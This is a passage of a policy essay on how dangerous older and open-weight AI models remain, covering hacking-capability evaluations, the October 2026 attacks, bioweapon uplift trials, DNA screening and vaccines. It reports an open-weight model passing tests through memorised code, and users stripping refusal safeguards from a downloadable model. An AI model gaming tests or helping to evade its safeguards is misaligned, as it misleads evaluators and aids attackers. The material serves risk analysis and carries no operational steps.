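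One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen were suitable for someone with technical training but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within NIST, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking skill.

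The other part used simulated networks, where a model had to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not at the frontier even when new.

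AISI estimates from these results that open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use than the closed models they were compared with.

| Cost | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short task | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |
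| One long run on a simulated network | About $85 | About $46 | About $85 | $1.19 |

*Costs at the developers' advertised prices. Task costs cover only tasks that both models in a pair (Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, or Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) always solved. A long run uses 100 million tokens.*

The study's networks had planted flaws, no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-run company. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stopped halfway lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. But the researchers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so they may have slightly underestimated them.

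AISI also warned that its estimate might not hold for the latest advances. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded, and nobody knew how soon open-weight models would match them.

At first, it seemed that downloadable models would take a while to catch up with the leading ones. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models gained full control in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none. Kimi K3 did better in "The Last Ones", a test of a multi-step attack, where it reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

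Only weeks later, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests on flaws in the same part of Chrome. It built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 also took full control in 4 per cent of 100 other tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 had managed. Anthropic sells a competing model and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous, but its results are consistent with an official estimate. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites NIST's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

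In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, Z.ai attributes every gain to further training of the base model behind GLM-5.2. Scores on tests of building exploits more than doubled. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had the starting point for a much more dangerous model. They still lacked Z.ai's training data, its engineers and enough computing power, but governments could probably supply all three. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who formerly led AI security at Meta, says he expects states to adapt open-weight models in this way.

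Test scores may exaggerate what these models can do with unfamiliar software. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this casts doubt on the scores of both open and closed models, though not necessarily on the gap between them. Remembered code would also help an attacker who targets popular open-source software.

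GLM-5.3 was further behind on longer attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12 in a different set of tests. But the open-weight models were improving quickly. In August, Kimi K3 had been the first of them to complete any of Irregular's scenarios.

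In November, the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by *WIRED*, the OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives and DeepSeek 73 per cent. In the harder of two simulated settings, where a model had to get from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. A DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3 and an OpenAI attempt $17 to $46. An attacker could make at least 15 DeepSeek attempts for the price of the most expensive OpenAI attempt, though more attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

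Open-weight models led another test that month, but against weaker closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in web applications built for the test, more than any of five closed models, and that GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent. The five included GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, neither of which was its maker's best model. The applications were new, so no model could have remembered them from training.

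### Mythos Preview and the argument that nothing happened

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Lawfare explains that this was meant to let them find and fix flaws before others had a similar model. OpenAI instead offered GPT-5.5 to all its customers. It relied on safeguards to block harmful requests and relaxed them for security professionals who proved their identity.

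Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would take about six months to catch up at finding software flaws. He thought every ransomware group would then be able to turn flaws into weapons cheaply and without leaving traces for the police.

His timing was about right. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic later found that users could alter GLM-5.3 to stop it refusing harmful requests, and that the altered model kept most of its ordinary abilities.

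In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) quotes his claim from a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that there was little sign that much had changed even though its weights had been public for over a month. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He expected that more attacks would have followed, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

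Lambert argues partly that an attacker needs more than a model. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, he had argued earlier that people who download a model may still lack the computing power and tools to use it well. He makes a similar point about Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, which works only if the attacker can get people to visit a particular website.

GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview, however. The two scored nearly the same at building browser exploits, but breaking into a whole network takes other skills. When the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on network attacks, Mythos scored 80, Kimi K3 scored 38, and GLM-5.2 scored 37. Only Mythos could take over the network without a stolen password, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The same report shows that the software around a model can change such rankings,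 so the gap may be smaller for a skilled attacker. Even so, Lambert's comparison is better supported for finding and exploiting flaws than for hacking as a whole.

The larger problem with his conclusion about April is that defenders had almost five months with Mythos Preview before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and they used that time to fix flaws. A quiet September could mean that the warnings were exaggerated, or that the head start worked. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had it while all 271 of Mozilla's flaws were still unfixed.

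Some evidence suggests that the head start mattered. According to a summary reproduced by Mediafax, a research paper on Project Glasswing compared 13 large American companies that had access with 267 Chinese technology companies that did not. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than the comparison would predict, or about 36 extra flaws per company each month. When they were compared with 26 large non-Chinese companies instead, the gain fell to about 40 per cent. Anthropic had chosen the participants, who may have been more active than others anyway, and the paper counts disclosed flaws rather than prevented attacks.

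Harm may also take more than a month to appear. Criminals have to learn to use a new model, build tools around it and choose victims, and a victim may not discover a break-in for months. GLM-5.3's first month can be evidence against a prediction of immediate collapse, but it is little evidence of whether crime will rise slowly.

Some specialists thought the danger had already arrived with weaker models. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that attackers would get similar tools whatever Anthropic did with its own model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe wanted the discussion to stop concentrating on keeping attackers away from frontier models. He expected attackers to use open-weight models to find unknown flaws without any AI company being able to see what they were doing. Yet Saxe told ChinaTalk that AI had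 so far favoured defenders, so his disagreement with Lambert is mainly about what comes next.

On 30 October, after a week and a half of bad news, Lambert still largely stood by his claim but was nervous. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability, but still thought that phrases such as "an actual disaster", which the podcaster Rob Wiblin had used in April about criminals getting Mythos, had gone too far.

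### The attacks of October 2026

The bad news began on 19 October, and some experts soon called the month "Black October". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce AI risks, summarised the events in its newsletter.

The most alarming case involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of the websites whose language outsiders can identify. Over several months, different security researchers, all using AI, had developed an exploit that could have let attackers steal data or place malicious links on trusted sites. PHP's maintainers announced on 20 October that an emergency update was coming, and a team led by Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, had fixes ready the next day. The US National Security Agency urged website owners to install them at once or take their sites offline. Many sites, including some government ones, went offline for a while.

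After the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws, as one would expect in a patch gap. The count does not show how many attempts succeeded or how many of the attackers used AI.

Reuters reported that one criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft announced that a hacker used an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. Companies in Japan and South Korea also suffered a wave of attacks. Microsoft issued its largest software update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws.

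These events are evidence about older AI only if the attackers used older AI, and for most of them the newsletter names no model.

| Event | Who used AI | Frontier or older model? |
|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Researchers, to find them and build an exploit | Unknown |
| Attempts to exploit the PHP flaws | Perhaps some attackers | Unknown |
| More than 100 companies hacked | One criminal | Unknown |
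| ARTEX attacks | One hacker | Unknown |
| Attacks in Japan and South Korea | Attackers | Unknown |
| Attack on refrigeration in French supermarkets | Nobody has confirmed any use of AI | Unknown |
| Microsoft's 1,400 fixes | Defenders, who apparently found many of the flaws with Claude | Closed, version unknown |
| Epoch AI's Firefox exploits | Researchers | Downloadable (GLM-5.3) |

*The first seven rows follow the Center for AI Safety's account.*

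Something is known about the model in two of these cases. One involved defenders using a closed model, and the other was a controlled experiment. None of the evidence here links a downloadable model to a serious criminal attack, so these events don't refute Lambert's claim about GLM-5.3. But they do make it harder to argue that AI hacking in general has had little effect.

They don't support his claim strongly either, because misuse of downloadable models is harder to trace. The developer of a closed model can spot and report a hacker, but nobody monitors a model on a criminal's own computer. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent closed models, and the share of attacks that use downloadable models could be much larger than the public record shows.

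In June, two months before GLM-5.3 came out, a consultant at GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks. He added that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs researchers had seen in real use were not very good.

The best-documented attack by an AI model in 2026 involved frontier models. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, took this as evidence that open models can protect many others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a critic called this overstated. The case at least shows that a defender can get some use out of an older model, even against a newer one.

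The number of disclosed flaws is also hard to interpret. Google's threat researchers found that the monthly rate of disclosures doubled during 2026, and attributed the rise to AI. The rise is partly good news, because many of the flaws had probably existed for years and owners can now repair them. But each disclosure also opens a patch gap, and security teams can install only a limited number of updates each week. Lambert says that emergency response teams were under strain in October, and takes their work as a sign that the system was coping.

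By early December, the worst predictions had not come true. The internet had kept working, and the PHP maintainers had released a patch within a day of the announcement. But the record is too short and too poorly attributed to show that downloadable models of this strength are safe. It fits an expensive period of repair at least as well as the view that there was nothing to fear.

### Well-defended networks and neglected ones

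A test published on 1 December shows how much the danger from older models depends on the target. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger protection than its earlier ones and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

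The older model's failure is encouraging for anyone who worries mainly about models behind the frontier, because it suggests that good security can stop a model that is only somewhat behind. On the web-application test in November, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol. If that result carries over to whole networks, the open-weight models of late 2026 would probably have failed against Zero Energy too.

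But the protection may not last long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one could match it between January and April 2027. A company whose defences are just good enough to stop today's downloadable models would need better defences by then.

The test also made the attack easier in some ways. Nobody was watching the network, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, but it still advised organisations to reconsider their risks.

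Less careful organisations don't have that margin. Kimi K3 could already complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network in one run out of ten. In summer 2026, the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's downloadable models to win a three-month contest for finding flaws in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations (Metz, *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*). Experts told Metz they expected more attacks in the near future and stronger defences later.

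Hacking is therefore a relative hazard for organisations that keep up with security patches, and the danger to them from any one model should fade within months or a few years. It is close to an absolute hazard for systems that nobody updates. A model that can break into an unpatched machine today will still be able to do so in ten years, at a small fraction of the cost, if the machine is still running and connected.

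Better AI might also find flaws that patches can't easily fix. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he no longer thinks the industry can patch every bug, and has suggested that models may find faults in hardware. Fixing a faulty chip can mean replacing it, which takes much longer and costs far more than a software update. If many important flaws turn out to be this hard to fix, hacking will be less of a relative hazard than the history of software suggests.

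Equipment outside the office may already be in a similar position. After the attack on French supermarkets, researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working exploits for the same refrigeration systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. At that price, cheaper AI would make little difference to an attacker, and the shops' safety depends on whether someone can update the refrigerators or disconnect them from the internet.

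## Biological weapons

People who compare AI with the fission bomb usually have biological weapons in mind, because a virus that killed people in 1950 could still kill them today. The release of a better AI model won't make the virus less infectious.

A disease could be worse than a bomb in one respect, because an explosion kills people within a certain distance, while a contagious disease can spread from the first patients to other continents. Some biological agents aren't contagious and would harm only the people exposed to them. Vaccines are medicine's closest equivalent to a security patch, but each person has to be vaccinated separately, and most people haven't been vaccinated against the agents that worry specialists most.

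### Cheap materials and scarce skill

Biological weapons don't require anything like fissile material, which takes large, expensive plants to make. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, notes that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes arms control easier. The Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but has no system for checking that its members comply. Hospitals, universities and drug companies own equipment that a weapons programme could use.

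Practical skill is harder to acquire because much of it is tacit knowledge, as in bomb-making. Cells die, samples get contaminated, and an experiment can fail for reasons that aren't in any manual.

In the early 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had great wealth, thousands of followers, its own laboratories and some members with scientific training, but it could not make a working biological weapon. It spent years trying and released what it had made in and around Tokyo several times. Investigators have linked no deaths to those releases. In at least one, the sect used a harmless strain of bacteria, of a kind that vets use as a vaccine. It was more successful with chemical weapons. In March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, one of whom died of her injuries in 2020.

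According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several people who work on biological risks mention Aum Shinrikyo when explaining their concern that AI could make biological attacks easier. Haste and secrecy probably hurt the sect too, so its failure doesn't prove that good advice would have been enough.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax letter attacks of 2001, which killed five people. Unlike Aum, Ivins had decades of training and no organisation behind him. If AI could give a group like Aum some of what Ivins knew, it would remove much of what has kept biological attacks rare.

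### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of this possibility. In summer 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with almost no experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

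For eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory without a teacher or written instructions. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, but even that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

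Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. They estimated a probability of about 85 per cent that AI helped at all. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

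The trial was too small for success rates this low. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from these models, but it could have missed a moderate one.

A real attacker's job would be harder in some ways, because the laboratory supplied the participants' equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one complete project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, none of which the participants could do.

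### Why models do so well on written tests

Written tests had led many people to expect a larger effect. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus laboratories. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than experts with doctorates on the institute's own troubleshooting questions.

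Novices also do much better with AI when the work is on paper or on a computer. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set as those with only the internet. Odds can make an effect look larger than it is. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54 per cent with AI, which is 2.7 times as high. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on computer-based biology tasks, and beat experts on some of them.

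*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects results from these studies and several others, including a trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.

| Study | What people did | Effect of AI compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | About 1.4 times the success per task (0.74 to 2.62) |
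| Anthropic, 2025 | Written plans | 2.53 times the score with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| AISI | Written laboratory instructions | 4.7 times the odds of a workable result |

*The measures differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.*

Better models can't explain the larger effects outside the laboratory, because participants in both the Zhang study and the laboratory trial could use o3 and Claude Opus 4. The kind of work probably matters more. Experts write the test questions in precise language and include the relevant facts. A beginner may not know which facts are relevant and can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

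A model can be excellent at one step of a project and still make little difference to the whole. Suppose a project has five steps and a beginner has an even chance of completing each. The chance of finishing is about 3 per cent. If AI makes one step certain, the chance rises to about 6 per cent. In a group of 75 people, four or five would then succeed instead of two or three, and a trial of this size could hardly detect the difference. If AI made four of the steps certain, the chance of finishing would rise to 50 per cent. The benefit may therefore look small for several generations of models and then grow quickly.

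### How much of the failure was the models' fault

A lack of hands-on skill may not have been the only obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focuses on a planning decision that participants could make entirely on a computer, before the practical part of one task.

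The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this decision right. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work. The notebooks showed that many had gone ahead with the wrong plan, and the models had often given bad advice. Only 29 had started with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the lab work may have been as high as 41 per cent instead of 21 per cent.

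The 41 per cent figure may overstate the ability of beginners in general, because people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only one simplified task. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. If they are right, a new trial might find a larger effect even if the participants were no more skilled at laboratory work.

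Nobody seems to have published such a trial yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes laboratory trials that are still at an early stage. AISI says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in their most successful task but did not find it. AISI has not published enough detail to explain the difference.

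Laboratory robots may also reduce the manual skill an experiment needs. In Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), *ABC-Bench*, AI agents outperformed the median expert on three sets of computer-based tasks, and programs that one model wrote for a laboratory robot worked when researchers ran them. Few people have such robots today. Like other equipment, they will probably get cheaper, which could make an old model more useful to an attacker even if the model doesn't change.

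### Known weapons and novel ones

In 2026, Anthropic set two thresholds for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters. In June, the company judged that its strongest models had not reached CB-2, though it said that without safeguards these models could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

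Known biological weapons are a greater concern than novel ones for older, cheaper AI models. The pathogens already exist, so the skill needed to misuse them doesn't rise as AI improves. Once a downloadable model can guide a beginner through the work, every copy can do so for as long as it runs. A novel weapon would require new science, which is likely to come first from the newest models and from users who are already experts. Companies and governments can monitor those users more easily than they can monitor everyone who has an old model.

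Defenders can also prepare vaccines, tests and treatments for known weapons before anyone attacks, but this gives them an advantage only if they do it.

Specialised biological models may be an exception to this order. As AlphaFold showed, they can be cheap to train from the start, so they might help with novel designs without first being expensive for years. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. According to Enikos' summary of a *New York Times* analysis, the danger comes less from today's chatbots than from such models. These tools are hard for beginners to use, but *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose AI agents could already take the first steps in operating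 them.

### Whether downloadable models have reached the level of concern

In mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Amodei says this is why the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. These include a classifier, which is a separate program that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Other companies have adopted similar measures, although no law requires them to.

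Such protections can make misuse considerably harder. When AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to get round the older system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get round the newer one's. But users of a downloadable model can cheaply remove its safeguards. They can also run it where nobody can detect misuse, as Pan and Cheng (2025) point out in *Unleashing AI for Peace*.

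Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025. If downloadable models trail by four to eight months, as AISI and Epoch AI estimate, one should have matched its general ability by about January 2026. By June, GLM-5.2 had matched the hacking ability of a Claude model nine months newer than Opus 4. Downloadable models have therefore very probably passed the level of general ability at which Anthropic added its safeguards.

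Biology could be different, because a developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training data. AISI describes early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, though it is unclear how well it works in practice. There is little direct evidence about open-weight models. In a small test, Reflection compared how much its own model, Beam, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 helped novices with planning. Kimi K3 helped more, but the difference was not statistically significant and the test involved no laboratory work.

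Passing this level would not prove that downloadable models are dangerous. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial, where AI did not significantly change how many people finished. Anthropic added its safeguards as a precaution, before anyone knew how far the results on paper would carry over to the laboratory.

### The dispute over skill and motive

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reported in January 2024 that the language models of the time had not measurably changed the risk of a biological attack. But in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that newer models can already guide motivated users. They also argue that safety tests underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that weapons development depends on skills nobody can put into words.

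Part of their evidence comes from people who completed difficult technical projects without formal training, such as the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives before his attacks in 2011. His case shows what a determined person can learn from written sources. But making explosives doesn't involve living material, or many of the problems that defeat beginners in biology. The laboratory trial, whose results came later, is better evidence about living material. It found a much smaller benefit than their argument would imply, at least for beginners with eight weeks to learn.

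Brent and McKelvey also say that tests overlook how much AI could help people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the same point, arguing that someone with university-level biology can ask better questions and judge the answers. The trial enrolled only novices, so it doesn't contradict either claim. Far fewer people have such training, but they start closer to success, so even modest help could matter more.

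On the other side, Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere and her colleagues reviewed the research available before the trial, found much of it speculative or weak in its methods, and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. In September 2026, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still described the effect of today's chatbots as relatively limited. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, think such reassurance relies too heavily on inexperience to prevent misuse. They argue, from about 60 years of combined laboratory work, that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills.

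This disagreement is partly about when older models become dangerous. If beginners fail because models give bad advice, better advice from frontier models will reach downloadable models within months and remain available. If beginners fail because laboratory work takes practice, better advice will help only up to a point, and the barrier could last much longer. The trial and the later study of its transcripts suggest that both causes matter.

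Amodei's main concern is that AI could give the ability to cause an epidemic to people who want to kill at random. Today, someone with that ability is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the patience and skill to learn how. If millions of people had the ability, an attack could happen even if very few of them wanted to carry one out.

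The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that such people might still not act. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and would take months of work, which many violent people don't have the patience for. He replies that organised terrorists do have patience, and that motives can change. The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria, had used several commercial AI models for tasks including designing explosive devices. That shows a terrorist group will use AI for weapons, though not that it would choose biological ones.

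The effect on actual attacks may also be smaller than the effect on laboratory skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. That is still a large increase in a risk of this kind, but it is less than fivefold because an attacker would need much more than laboratory skill.

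### Rebuilding the barrier with DNA screening

If AI makes skill less scarce, governments can try to make dangerous synthetic DNA harder to get. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Screening these orders means checking whether they contain a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

Screening has developed slowly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it back to 2002, when scientists showed that they could build a virus from synthetic DNA. Companies began to develop screening software in the mid-2000s, but using it remained voluntary. Amodei cites a study by MIT researchers in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that they should have stopped.

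On 5 November 2026, the White House published stricter rules for synthetic DNA, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every customer and use screening software that NIST has tested. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. In 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

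The rules take full effect in October 2027. At the recent pace, a downloadable model could match today's frontier before then. The rules also don't cover privately funded buyers, and suppliers that serve only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening. Congress is considering two bills that could close this gap. In a June open letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for a legal screening requirement (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

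American rules can't bind every supplier abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might follow them to keep selling to American customers, and describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even if they succeed, some suppliers will still not do this screening.

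Screening DNA orders also protects less reliably than controlling fissile material. Living things reproduce, unlike uranium, so failing to stop one order may matter far more. Skilled attackers may also find ways to avoid buying synthetic DNA. Screening is still worth having, because AI would help beginners most, and they are also the most likely to depend on a supplier.

### Vaccines and early detection

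Vaccines and treatments could reduce the damage from an attack, but they have to arrive while the disease is still spreading. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020. Britain approved a vaccine in early December, almost 11 months later, which was very fast by earlier standards. Governments and vaccine funders have since adopted a target of 100 days.

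Even 100 days is a long time in a fast epidemic. If doctors detected an outbreak at 100 cases and the number doubled every week, there would be about 1.6 million cases after 14 weeks. A vaccine that arrived on schedule might therefore still be too late for most of the people it could have saved. Detecting the outbreak two weeks earlier, at 25 cases, would reduce the total after the same delay to about 400,000. Real epidemics slow down as people avoid one another and recover with some immunity, but early detection is still valuable for the same reason.

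Amodei expects defence to remain at a disadvantage because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment all require people to organise quickly. Better AI may help scientists design a vaccine in days, but trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time.

Governments have begun to spend more on these defences. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping with weapons. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening only one of many necessary measures. She wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

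Good masks, better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air could slow many airborne diseases, including new ones, even before anyone identifies the pathogen. They would work whether the attacker used an old AI model or a new one, but ventilation and lamps would help only in buildings where they were installed before the outbreak.

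## Fraud, persuasion and AI systems outside human control

Fraud happens constantly and each success usually harms one person or company, unlike a biological attack, which would be rare and might kill millions. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts almost 3,000 internet crime complaints a day. Old supercomputers and fission bombs are poor comparisons for fraud, political persuasion and AI systems that escape human control. In all three cases, an old AI model may work as well as ever while the people and institutions around it change.

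### Cloned voices and fake investments

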